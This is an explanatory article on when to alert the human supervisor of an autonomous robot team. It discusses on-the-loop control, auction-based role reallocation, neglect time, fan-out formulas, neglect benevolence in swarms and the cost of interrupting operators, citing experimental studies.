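# When to Alert the Human Supervisor of an Autonomous Robot Team

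## What does it mean to supervise a robot team "on the loop"?

In supervisory control, a person sets the goals and limits while the machines' own controllers do the moment-to-moment work. The person watches and changes the instructions when necessary. Operators have long run pipelines and process plants this way. In robotics the alternative is teleoperation, where a person drives the robot directly, which takes about one operator per robot. A team of robots that can divide up its own work needs, in principle, only one supervisor.

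A robot team can reorganise itself many times a minute, faster than anyone can follow. Every alert about a change takes the supervisor's attention away from something else, but a supervisor who hears nothing for a long time may be unready when the team needs help. Designers therefore have to decide which events justify an alert and when to send it.

For example, *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight small drones searching for one missing person in an area of 64 square sectors. Each drone sweeps its sectors in parallel strips. When a drone detects a possible victim, it stops and recruits its three nearest neighbours, which form a triangle around the spot and take their own readings. The find counts only if all of them confirm it. The simulation had no human operator, but we can imagine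 one who watches the eight drones move on a map and can redirect or ground any of them.

### In, on and out of the loop

If every drone had to wait for that operator's approval before it acted, the operator would be in the loop. An operator on the loop watches a team that acts without waiting, and can step in. If nobody can intervene once the drones have taken off, people are out of the loop. (Researchers on automation also say "out of the loop" of an operator who still has authority but has lost track of events, which is a different matter.)

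DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds only two categories in a 1965 review for NASA: control systems with a human in the loop and closed-loop systems without one. By 2012, Human Rights Watch was dividing robotic weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command, those that act under a person who can override them, and those that need no human input.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop", because which label applies depends on what one counts as part of the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only the control of speed and distance. Robot teams have the same ambiguity. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising large fleets in which the operator can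 approve the formation of teams, but the robots in each team then divide the subtasks among themselves. The operator is therefore in the loop when teams are formed and on the loop when subtasks are assigned.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the metaphor more broadly, because "human in the loop" can suggest safety without anyone showing what the human does. But they accept that robots have a real loop, in which information flows from sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the motors, and a person can monitor or reprogram the circuit. So "on the loop" works for a robot team if the writer says which decision it refers to, which here is who does which task.

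Large teams give designers a reason to use this arrangement. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In one, a single mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite positioning. The other considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. One person giving instructions one at a time cannot pick routes, resolve collisions, assign objectives and restore radio links for a whole team. *GURU* proposes that the person remain responsible for the mission's intent and constraints, for handling exceptions and for authorizing certain acts.

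### How a team reassigns a role

Role reallocation is the robots' own reassignment of who does which task. A failure can set it off, and so can a new target, as when three drones leave their sectors to check a possible victim. One common mechanism is an auction. Giacomossi and colleagues use a reverse auction, in which the lowest price wins, and it goes like this when a drone's battery fails:

1. The system detects the fault and releases every sector that the drone still owned.
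2. Each healthy drone computes a price for each released sector. The price is 2 × (1 + d/10), where d is the drone's distance from the middle of the sector. At a distance of 2 the price is 2.4, and at a distance of 5 it is 3.0.
3. The lowest bidder gets the sector, so long as its remaining budget covers the price. The budget keeps one drone from taking everything and draining its own battery.
4. The winner plans a sweep of the new sector and flies there.

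After a single failure, the team reassigned an average of 6.5 tasks without anyone's approval. It found and confirmed its target in 99 of 100 runs with no failures, in 97 with one failed drone and in 93 with two.

Other teams assign tasks without bids. In some methods, each robot works out the assignment for the whole team from what it knows of the others, then carries out its own share. Either way, the operator sees much the same thing, a dot changing course on the map.

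### What "under a second" covers

Whether a reallocation takes less than a second depends on when the timing stops. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six methods that need no central planner and reports computation times for five of them, measured on a laptop as four simulated robots divided ten targets among themselves. The median time ranged from 4.88 milliseconds for the fastest method to 1.346 seconds for the slowest.

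Those figures are for an initial division of the work, with the robots standing still, and they include repeated rounds to check that the result had settled. Repairs in the middle of a mission seem to take less computing time. The slowest method used 9.6 seconds over a ten-target mission, in about 92 calls, or about a tenth of a second per call. Larger problems can take much longer. With 50 targets, the initial division took 0.145 seconds with the fastest method and more than five minutes with the slowest.

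Communication adds further delay, which Lott and Honary set at about 40 milliseconds per message, so several exchanges still fit into a second. Lost messages are a bigger problem than slow ones. When the simulated radio dropped half of the messages, two methods still reached a stable assignment in all 100 trials, while the other three did so in nine, four and three trials.

The robots then have to move. In the same benchmark, a robot takes about 1.6 seconds to cross one grid square, so a robot sent ten squares away arrives about 16 seconds after a decision that may have taken milliseconds. Planning the movement can add little to this delay. Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, computed new paths for 24 simulated quadrotors in 29.1 milliseconds after a no-fly zone appeared in front of them.

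The search drones reassigned tasks much more slowly than the benchmark would suggest. Giacomossi and colleagues measured an average of 13.1 seconds between a failure and the reassignment of the failed drone's tasks with one failure, and 17.7 seconds with two. Neither figure includes the flight to the new sector. The standard deviations, 21.2 and 26.6 seconds, are larger than the averages, so some runs took far longer. The price formula is simple arithmetic and cannot account for these delays. Perhaps some released sectors stayed unassigned until a drone had enough budget to bid on them. A physical network could be slower still, because the simulation used a central program as its auctioneer and had no radio delay.

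A small team can therefore compute a new assignment and exchange a few messages over a good link in under a second, but the whole process, from one robot's failure to another's arrival, may take longer.

| Stage | Measured or assumed time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Computing an initial assignment | 4.88 ms to 1.346 s | Four robots, ten targets |
| Delivering one message | about 40 ms | Same benchmark |
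| Moving one grid square | about 1.6 s | Same benchmark |
| Failure to reassignment | 13.1 s or 17.7 s on average | Eight search drones, one or two failures |

A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light flashes, and that requires no understanding. The operator of the search team has to notice that something has changed, work out which drone it concerns and why, judge whether the team's own remedy is good enough, and then give a command. That takes seconds at best, and longer if the operator was busy with something else.

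Processing the command also takes time. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that accepts instructions in ordinary language during a mission. In simulation, it typically needed about five seconds to turn a new task into updated assignments and routes.

An operator on the loop therefore cannot realistically veto a reallocation that takes a tenth of a second, but can still affect what follows, such as a drone's half-minute flight towards a power line. The operator's ability to do so depends on the response margin, which is the time between an alert and the last moment when a human response can change the outcome. The speed of the reallocation does not determine this margin. Whether such late intervention amounts to real oversight is a separate question.

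### Most changes need no response

Changes happen too often to alert the operator to each one. In Lott and Honary's ten-target missions, the robots ran their allocation software between 67 and 132 times, depending on the method. With the method that ran it least, the busiest robot made about 22 moves, or about 35 seconds of travel, so the team ran the software nearly twice a second. Not every run gives a robot a new role, but the runs come too fast for an operator to read. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, 80 robots completed 482 subtasks in about 180 seconds, almost three per second. Their design keeps local replanning inside each team and sends the operator only aggregated results.

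The team has usually dealt with the problem already. If a drone fails and its neighbour takes over the sector, the operator has nothing to add. Giacomossi and colleagues report a 93% success rate with two failed drones, and they attribute the failed missions to drones that got stuck while moving. Alerting the operator to a drone that had stopped making progress would therefore have been more useful than reporting each reassignment, since the reassignments worked.

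A team also cannot absorb the loss of an ability that only one robot has. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, took five walking and wheeled robots to a Swiss quarry to rehearse prospecting on the Moon, with one main operator. Water damage disabled one of the scouts. Other robots could take over its exploring, but only that scout could detect rocks automatically, so people had to pick out the targets by hand from maps and camera images. A list of role changes would not distinguish this loss from one that the other robots could fully cover.

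The test also suggests how busy an operator may be when an alert arrives. During the 40-minute mission, the operator was occupied 78.2% of the time, with 31.4% spent driving robots by hand, 27.3% on active monitoring and 19.5% on troubleshooting. This was despite the robots scoring 86% on a measure of how far they worked without help. An alert in such a mission would probably have interrupted another task. However, this was a single mission with slow robots and many technical problems, and it did not measure how quickly the operator reacted.

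An operator's intervention does not always help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier work by Robinson and colleagues, who compared fully autonomous search-and-rescue teams with teams that had a human operator. Some interventions helped, such as redirecting robots to cover the ground better or guiding them through difficult terrain. Others were unnecessary or made things worse. An unnecessary alert can therefore do more than distract the operator. It can also harm performance if it prompts the operator to correct a team that was doing well.

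### What a team can send

An alert is one way of informing an operator. It is a signal, such as a tone or a flashing symbol, that is meant to draw attention to an event, and it interrupts whatever the operator was doing. A passive display change does not interrupt. Wang and colleagues' interface, for example, has a map of the robots' positions and charts of each team's progress that update as the work goes on. An operator can look at them when convenient, but can also miss a change entirely.

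A periodic summary collects changes and presents them at set times. For the search drones, it might list seven drones flying, 41 sectors searched, and six sectors reassigned since the last summary. The operator then doesn't have to work out what has happened by watching dots move on a screen. However, a change that happens just after one summary isn't reported until the next.

Unlike all of these, a request for a decision stops some part of the work until a person answers. In the quarry, a robot that reached a measuring position sent an image to the control station and suspended its mission while a scientist chose the exact point to measure and the operator adjusted the robot's arm. Wang and colleagues' system has a comparable stop for contradictory orders. If an operator demands that a task finish at once but also withholds the only robot able to do it, the software issues a warning identifying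 the conflict and does not replan until the operator revises the orders. The operator is back in the loop for that one decision, and a slow answer wastes robot time.

The same event can call for any of these, depending on the state of the mission. When the first of eight drones fails and its neighbours can cover for it, a change of colour on the map and a line in the next summary are enough. The third failure may leave too few drones to finish before dark. That deserves an alert, though it might wait a minute if the operator is guiding another drone past an obstacle and the response margin allows it. If the remaining drones can search either the riverbank or the wood but not both, the team needs the operator to decide which. How long each message can wait depends partly on neglect time, the time a robot can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

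## How long can a robot team be left alone?

A robot that follows a list of waypoints may do well unattended for a minute before getting stuck behind a box, while one that a person drives with a joystick stops being useful almost as soon as the person looks away. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) describe this difference with two quantities in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Neglect time is the expected time a robot can be ignored before its performance falls below a threshold the designer chooses. Interaction time is the expected time a person must then spend on the robot to bring it back to peak performance.

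*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) breaks interaction time down into understanding the robot's situation, deciding what it should do and entering the instruction. The robot may keep getting worse while the operator is still working out what is wrong, so the operator has to turn back to it some time before it reaches the threshold.

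### Measuring neglect with a second task

To measure how a robot performs without attention, an experimenter has to divert the person's attention for a known time, which Crandall and colleagues did with a second task. Forty students guided a simulated robot through mazes. When a student had finished with the robot, they clicked a button, and the software locked them out of controlling that robot for 5 to 60 seconds. During that time, they guided another robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers could then plot how the first robot's performance fell during the gap and how fast it recovered afterwards.

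Performance here means the distance the robot gained towards its goal in a short interval, divided by the distance it could have gained at top speed. A robot that drives straight to its goal at full speed scores 1, and a robot that stands still scores 0.

Each student used two of three kinds of control: a joystick, single instructions such as "turn left at the next intersection", or a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect in a moderately complex maze, robots following waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity. With the other two methods, performance had fallen to zero or close to it.

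Eight more students then drove a real robot through a condemned building and played Tetris as their second task. Performance again dropped less under neglect with waypoints, but peak performance was higher with single instructions, partly because errors in the real robot's position estimate put some waypoints in the wrong place.

A robot's neglect time therefore depends on how much performance the designer requires. An operator could leave the simulated waypoint robot alone for about 30 seconds if the designer accepts 40% of capacity, but would need to return sooner if the designer wants 60%. More clutter and more junctions also shorten the time. A different group of operators might shorten it too, and Crandall and colleagues advise measuring it with people whose skills match those of the eventual users.

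Neglect time is also an average, so it is a risky guide to how long a system can hold back alerts. A robot with an average neglect time of 60 seconds may often get into trouble after 20. Crandall and colleagues mention that the threshold could be set another way, such as by requiring 90% confidence that the robot will not fail. That would suit alerting better, although their experiments used average performance.

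### From one robot to several

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle. Crandall and colleagues derive it for identical robots that work independently. While the operator leaves one robot alone for its neglect time (NT), they can attend to others, each of which takes one interaction time (IT). The number of other robots that fit into the gap is NT / IT, and the original robot adds one more:

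fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each robot can go 60 seconds alone and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. The operator attends to robot A for the first 15 seconds, then to B, C, D and E in turn. They finish with E at 75 seconds, just as A's 60 seconds alone run out. With a sixth robot, A would spend 15 seconds of every round below its threshold.

This schedule leaves the operator no spare time, because each of the five robots takes 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's attention. With three robots, the operator would have 30 seconds in every 75 to study the map or read a summary. In *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, a lecture on controlling robot teams, Sycara (2016) accordingly calls fan-out an upper bound with many practical limits.

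One such limit is that robots wait. Crandall and Cummings discuss a version of the formula that adds waiting time (WT) to interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 5 seconds of waiting, the operator can handle 60 / (15 + 5) + 1 = 4 of the same robots, one fewer than with no waiting.

A robot may wait in the middle of an interaction, in a queue while the operator deals with another robot, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. An alert can directly remove only the unnoticed wait. If all 5 seconds were of that kind, a prompt alert could bring the number back up to five. If the robot is in a queue, the operator is already busy, and another alert will not give the operator more time. Waiting also depends on team size, so a designer cannot measure it with three robots and assume that it will be the same with eight.

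Researchers still use the measure. *FleetScape*, a 2026 paper on a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, describes fan-out as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control, based on how long a drone stays active and how long an interaction takes.

### Where the formula fails

The schedule from A to E works because the robots need help one after another, which real robots do not reliably do. Suppose each of the five needs attention 20% of the time, at random and independently of the others. At any given moment, there is about a 33% chance that none of them needs help and about a 26% chance that two or more do. The operator would sometimes be idle and sometimes behind, even though the average demand exactly matches what one person can supply.

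*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manipulation tasks, calculates how much of a shared operator's time ten robots would take. A robot handling test tubes needed 42 seconds of human intervention in a 1,365-second run, so ten would occupy the operator 30.8% of the time. For the easiest of the four tasks, the figure was 8.5%. By the fan-out formula, one person could look after more than thirty of the test-tube robots. But the paper warns that these averages don't put an upper bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and the measurements came from one robot at a time. It proposes, but did not test, staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help.

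*A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) also reports queues, in a simulation of delivery robots that rely on hospital staff for help. Increasing the fleet from one robot to four raised the demand for human support from about 29 minutes to between 96 and 100 minutes per day, adjusted for hospital size. With only two robots, the average wait for support was already 1.86 or 2.80 minutes, depending on how the software dispatched them. Every fleet made more late deliveries than the staff did without robots, which the paper attributes to human support and queues. These robots shared several helpers, so the waits do not directly apply to a team with one supervisor, but two minutes would probably be too long for a drone to hover while waiting for help.

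The count is also harder to work out when the robots differ. Crandall and colleagues require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If three robots need 15 seconds of attention each and a fourth can go only 30 seconds alone, the team fails the test, because the other three take 45 seconds. The operator might cope by visiting the fourth robot twice as often, but the test doesn't allow for this because it is based on visiting every robot once per round.

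### Robots that depend on one another

The requirement that robots be independent is a bigger problem for self-organising teams. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent only if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The eight search drones meet neither condition, because neighbours take over a failed drone's sectors and a find needs confirmation from three other drones.

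Robots that can cover for each other may let one person handle more of them than the formula predicts. Crandall and colleagues saw this in their own experiment. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used the results to predict how teams of three robots would perform, and then had another 24 people run those teams. The robots had to collect nine goals in a maze, and any robot could collect any goal.

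Most predictions were close, but in complex mazes with robots that needed a lot of guidance, people finished much faster than predicted. They had parked the robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. So a robot left alone for a long time might have had nothing to do, rather than being in trouble.

Adding robots need not add supervisory work in proportion if the robots cooperate. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, analysed remote supervision of autonomous cars merging into traffic among human drivers. When the autonomous cars cooperated, the number of supervisors needed per car fell as more of the traffic became autonomous. This is a mathematical result about merging, not a trial with operators.

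Dependence between robots can also increase the demand for attention. If one of the three drones called to confirm a find gets stuck, it holds up the others at the site. In the quarry rehearsal, the loss of one specialised scout left people with extra work. Counting robots and dividing by an average would miss both cases.

Some operators direct a swarm as a whole instead of attending to individual robots, so interaction time per vehicle means little for them. Oregon State University describes military field tests in which one commander deployed more than 100 vehicles by choosing a "play" for the swarm, much as a quarterback would, and making small adjustments to it.

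For a team like this, it would make more sense to define neglect time for the whole team, as how long the search can go on at an acceptable rate without a person. A drone with a dead battery has no neglect time left, yet the simulated search team nearly always succeeded without that drone. One could measure this with the same second-task method by locking the operator out of the entire team. Crandall and colleagues left interdependent robots for future work.

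### Neglect time depends on the person too

Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas with 12 people, who each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze before it blew up, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on a video feed.

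Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams. The researchers estimated the actual fan-out at between four and six robots. None of the four methods they tried consistently predicted a value in that range.

The basic formula's estimate rose almost in line with the number of robots in the test. The version that includes waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. One reason might be that it counts a robot's time in the queue as operator time, even though the operator is serving another robot then.

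The basic formula went wrong because neglect times were much longer in the larger teams. This was partly because robots in those teams travelled to objects deeper in the maze. People with only two robots also had time to change a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, which ended the neglect period before the robot needed attention. The measured time therefore depended on both how long the robot could manage alone and how long the person chose to leave it.

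Records of past missions can mislead anyone who uses them to set a quiet interval, the time for which a system holds back non-urgent alerts. If operators checked a robot every 20 seconds, it did not necessarily need checking that often. Operators may also have neglected a robot for too long without the records showing it. In the same experiment, people became worse at choosing which robot to help as the team grew.

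### When a swarm does better alone

Neglect time is based on the idea that a robot performs worse the longer a person ignores it. This is not always true of swarms, in which many simple robots coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. A swarm may need time to settle after a command, and a second command that comes too soon can disrupt it. Leaving the swarm alone can therefore improve its performance for a while, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence.

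Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, looked for the effect in an experiment with 21 people. Each person steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, which put a scattered swarm at a disadvantage.

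The main command gave the swarm a heading. Each robot misread it slightly because of errors in its sense of direction, then corrected itself by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. Each new heading introduced new errors, so the averaging had to start again. A separate command made the robots keep a suitable distance from one another.

Each operator did the task under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, so the operator saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The last condition had the same delay but added a display that predicted where each robot would be.

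| Average per person | No delay | 10 s delay each way | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

Connectivity here is computed from the network of robots within range of each other. It is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups, and rises as the links between robots become harder to break. With the delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues interpreted this as support for neglect benevolence, because people who waited to see the result of one command gave the robots time to settle before the next.

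The evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the delay rather than how long people waited. The delay made people command less often, but it also left them with an out-of-date picture, and they found fewer targets. Connectivity helps the mission but is not its goal. The predictive display removed much of the handicap while people still gave few commands. Even then, they found slightly fewer targets than with no delay, though the difference was not statistically significant. So fewer commands did not go with more targets in any condition. A direct test would give everyone an up-to-date picture and make some of them wait.

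Sycara, who worked on the experiment, later cited it as evidence that delaying human input could improve performance. That claim goes beyond what the target counts support. The stronger argument for waiting is mathematical.

### The best moment for a command

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, and Sycara's lecture explains the definition. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving a human input immediately leads to worse performance than giving it later. The definition assumes a given set of rules for how the swarm moves, a given input and new goal, and a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

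If the measure is total time, we can write the problem in one line. Let x(t) be the state that the swarm has reached after t seconds of pursuing its old goal, and let T(x) be the time it needs to get from state x to the new goal. The total is

J(t) = t + T(x(t))

and the optimal input time is the t that makes J smallest. Waiting another second pays off as long as it shortens the remaining trip by more than a second.

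A made-up example with one robot on a straight track shows how this can happen. The robot starts 10 metres from its goal, and its speed each second is one tenth of the distance it has left, so it slows down as it gets closer. The operator wants it to stop 1 metre short of the old goal, to within 10 centimetres. If they give the command immediately, the robot moves more slowly because its goal is nearer, and it takes 45 seconds. If they let it continue towards the old goal, it covers the same stretch faster and comes within 10 centimetres of the new goal in 22 seconds, which is when they should give the command. If they wait 30 seconds, the robot overshoots and has to come back, taking 46 seconds in total.

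If the new goal were behind the robot, any waiting would waste time, so operators should not always wait. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that waiting helps in some states of a system, and their paper gives an algorithm to find the best moment. According to Sycara, the proof covers all stable linear time-invariant systems, which settle down by themselves under linear rules that stay the same over time.

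In one of Sycara's examples, a command to change formation at 10.0 seconds came too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, while a later command got all of them there. Some deadlines can be met only by waiting. For example, the robot on the track would miss a 30-second deadline if the operator acted at once.

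The proof does not cover a team that reallocates roles by auction. Such a team is not a linear system, because a robot's destination jumps whenever it wins a new task. It seems plausible that an operator who redirects a drone during an auction could disrupt an assignment that was about to settle, but that would need a separate test.

### Can people learn to wait?

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people choose when to divert a swarm from one formation to another, and compared their timing with the optimum. People learned to choose times close to the optimum. They did better when the display showed the quantities on which the robots were converging, which are hard to make out from a cloud of moving dots.

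*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, also reports from that earlier work that people almost always acted before the optimal time. Alerts could make this bias worse, since an alert tends to make people feel that they should do something.

Software could calculate the timing for supervisors, but they may not use it. In an experiment by Li, Nam and colleagues, 11 of 21 participants had access to a planning aid. They entered how long each stage of a swarm's movement should last, and the aid worked out the best sequence of behaviours to fill those times. They used it for only about a quarter of their sequences, and their paths were not significantly shorter than those of participants without it. The aid could take up to 8 seconds to answer and sometimes seemed to ignore obvious obstacles. Because participants still chose the timing,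 the experiment is better evidence of whether people accept such help than of whether optimal timing works.

Even a well-timed command can do harm if the swarm follows it too closely. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm modelled on honeybees that had to choose the best of several sites. The simulated operator drew robots towards a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots when the operator's signals had a weak influence, and at least 80% when the influence was strong.

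### Alert early, command later

Neglect benevolence is a reason to delay some commands, but not to keep the operator uninformed. In Carnegie Mellon University's summary of a doctoral thesis on the subject, the operator first learns that the mission's goals have changed and then has to decide when to pass this on to the swarm.

The operator can prepare the command while the swarm settles. In the formation example, the best moment for the command was 20.6 seconds into the run. If the operator needs 8 seconds to understand the situation and enter the command, the alert has to arrive by 12.6 seconds. If the system held the alert until 20.6 seconds because the swarm was still settling, the command would come 8 seconds late.

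People tend to act too soon, so an early alert should also indicate when to act. The display could show a countdown, or the operator could enter the command immediately and let the software release it at the calculated time. The second option frees the operator for other work, but they would need a way to cancel the command if things changed before its release.

None of this applies to a command that prevents damage, because the calculations above are for finding the fastest route to a goal. If a drone is flying towards a power line, the operator should be alerted at once, and the order to stop should go out immediately, even if it breaks up the formation.

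## What does an interruption cost the operator?

An early alert gives the operator time to prepare a response, but it often arrives while they are busy with something else. Suppose the search team's operator is steering drone 3 around a radio mast, one waypoint at a time, when a tone sounds because drone 6 is losing battery power too fast. The operator finishes entering the waypoint, checks drone 6's charge, and decides it can complete its sector before flying home. When they return to drone 3, they have to remember which waypoint comes next.

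Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, put these events on a timeline. The interruption lag is the time from the alert to the start of the new task. The operator here spends it finishing a waypoint. The resumption lag is the time from the end of the new task to the operator's first action on the original one.

If the operator spends 20 seconds on drone 6 and another 2 seconds finding their place again, drone 3 goes 22 seconds without attention. If drone 6 needed a decision, the operator would have had to spend the 20 seconds at some point, so the interruption added the 2 seconds, plus any mistakes that follow. If the alert was unnecessary, it wasted all 22 seconds.

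### Why it is hard to pick up where one left off

The usual explanation is the memory-for-goals model of Altmann and Trafton (2002). A goal is an intention to do something, such as "put the next waypoint north of the mast". Each goal has a level of activation, which rises when a person uses the goal and decays when they don't. When people rely on memory for what to do next, they retrieve the most active goal. During an interruption, they use the new task's goals while the suspended goal's activation decays, so a goal from the new task may be more active when they return to the old one.

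Trafton and colleagues give a simplified formula for intervals of up to a few tens of seconds:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal, and T is the time since they formed it. The model assumes that one retrieval takes about a tenth of a second. An operator who concentrates on the next waypoint for one second therefore retrieves that goal about 10 times, which gives an activation of ln(10 / 1), or 2.3. Activation falls to 1.6 three seconds into an interruption and to 0.9 after 15 seconds, so the goal loses as much activation in the first 3 seconds as in the next 12.

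The formula also shows why a short warning should help. If the warning gives the operator one more second to concentrate on the waypoint before turning away, n rises to 20, and the activation after 15 seconds of interruption is still about 1.6. Objects on the screen can help too, because seeing something connected with a goal raises the goal's activation. A half-drawn route that stays visible, for example, may remind the operator what they were about to do.

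To test the effect of a warning, Trafton and colleagues had 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory play a planning game with tanks. Eight of them saw a flashing window 8 seconds before each interruption, and nine had no warning. The warned group prepared more, judging by what they said aloud as they worked, and resumed the game faster. The unwarned group got faster with practice, so people can partly adapt to sudden interruptions.

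The software in that experiment moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated all the windows, so people couldn't use them to find their place. A warning might matter less on a screen that shows operators where they left off. Consistent with this, Morgan, Patrick and Tiley's *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy* found that a 5-second delay before interrupting a copying task helped people resume from memory when looking the information up again took more effort.

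### Errors after a few seconds

Even a brief interruption can make people lose their place in a procedure. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested this with 300 students and a task of seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. At each step, the student looked at a letter and a digit on the screen and chose between two answers. For example, at U they said whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, and at N they said whether the letter was near or far from the start of the alphabet. After L they started again at U. The screen did not show which step came next, so they had to remember it.

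About every six steps of the main task, a box appeared and students had to type a few characters into it. When they had to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they got the next step wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for later steps. When they had to type only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds and so lasted no longer than a single step of the main task, the figures were 4.3% and 2.0%.

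The students hardly slowed down. After the longer interruptions, their first answer took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73, and after the shorter ones there was no measurable delay. Interruptions made them more likely to do the wrong step, often by repeating the one they had completed before the interruption, but no worse at carrying out the steps themselves.

An operator who follows a procedure from memory might make the same kind of mistake, such as sending a command twice or skipping a check. The operator might not notice the error, and a system that measures only response times might not detect it. A display that marks completed steps could prevent some of these errors.

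### Longer and harder interruptions

Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured how interruptions affect the resumption lag, the time a person takes to resume a task. In their first experiment, 12 students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the screen switched to another task, and they followed a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. After returning to the recorder, they took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their first click, compared with an average of 0.95 seconds between clicks in trials without interruptions. The interruption therefore added about 0.6 seconds.

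That comparison may understate the delay. Between interruptions, the same students clicked every 0.51 seconds, nearly twice as fast as in the uninterrupted trials. Compared with this faster pace, each return to the task added about a second. People sometimes speed up to compensate for interruptions, so total task time can hide the delay each one causes.

A second experiment used interruptions of up to 58 seconds. The lag grew quickly at first and began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Monk and colleagues fitted this curve, where d is the length of the interruption in seconds and ln is the natural logarithm:

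resumption lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(d)

This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58 seconds.

The curve suggests that combining messages would save time. The resumption lags after three separate 5-second interruptions would total about 4.0 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds after a single 15-second interruption. The actual saving may be smaller, since Monk found in earlier work that people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they rehearsed their place more.

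The difficulty of the interruption also mattered. In the third experiment, 36 students were interrupted by either a blank screen, the aeroplane task, or a task in which they heard a series of letters and judged whether each came earlier or later in the alphabet than the previous one. The average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds. The letter task was so demanding that students had little chance to rehearse. Each extra second of it added 39 milliseconds to the lag, compared with 11 for the blank screen. Students also returned to the wrong step more often after the letter task. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) also found that longer and more complex interruptions made people slower to resume a puzzle.

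An alert should disrupt the operator less if they can resolve it at a glance than if they have to do a calculation. For example, "Drone 6 will land 4 minutes early, sector covered" is easier to handle than a battery voltage from which the operator has to work out the same thing.

These lags are far shorter than the 23 minutes that people are often said to need to refocus after an interruption. That figure is usually traced to interviews with Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who studied office workers. It measures how long people took to get back to the interrupted work, and they typically did other work in between. It is therefore a poor guide to how long an operator needs to refocus when they return to a drone as soon as they have dealt with an alert.

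### When the mission has moved on

The video recorder was in the same state when the students returned to it after an interruption. A robot team keeps working while its operator is away, so the operator also has to find out what has changed.

Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, had 12 people each command a simulated team of drones that protected a convoy. Three times during a 15- to 20-minute mission, the commander went to another room for one minute to work on a puzzle or a maths problem. After returning, the six people without military training took an average of 13.4 seconds to make their first action to deal with the new situation. The six in officer training took an average of 20.4 seconds, but the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

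These times are about ten times as long as the lags in Monk's experiments, but they cover more than remembering a goal, since the commander also had to look over several screens, notice a problem and choose a response. Five of the 12 said they compared the map with their memory of it. Six others said they did this and also made a mental note of the time they left, so that they could later pick out the new status messages.

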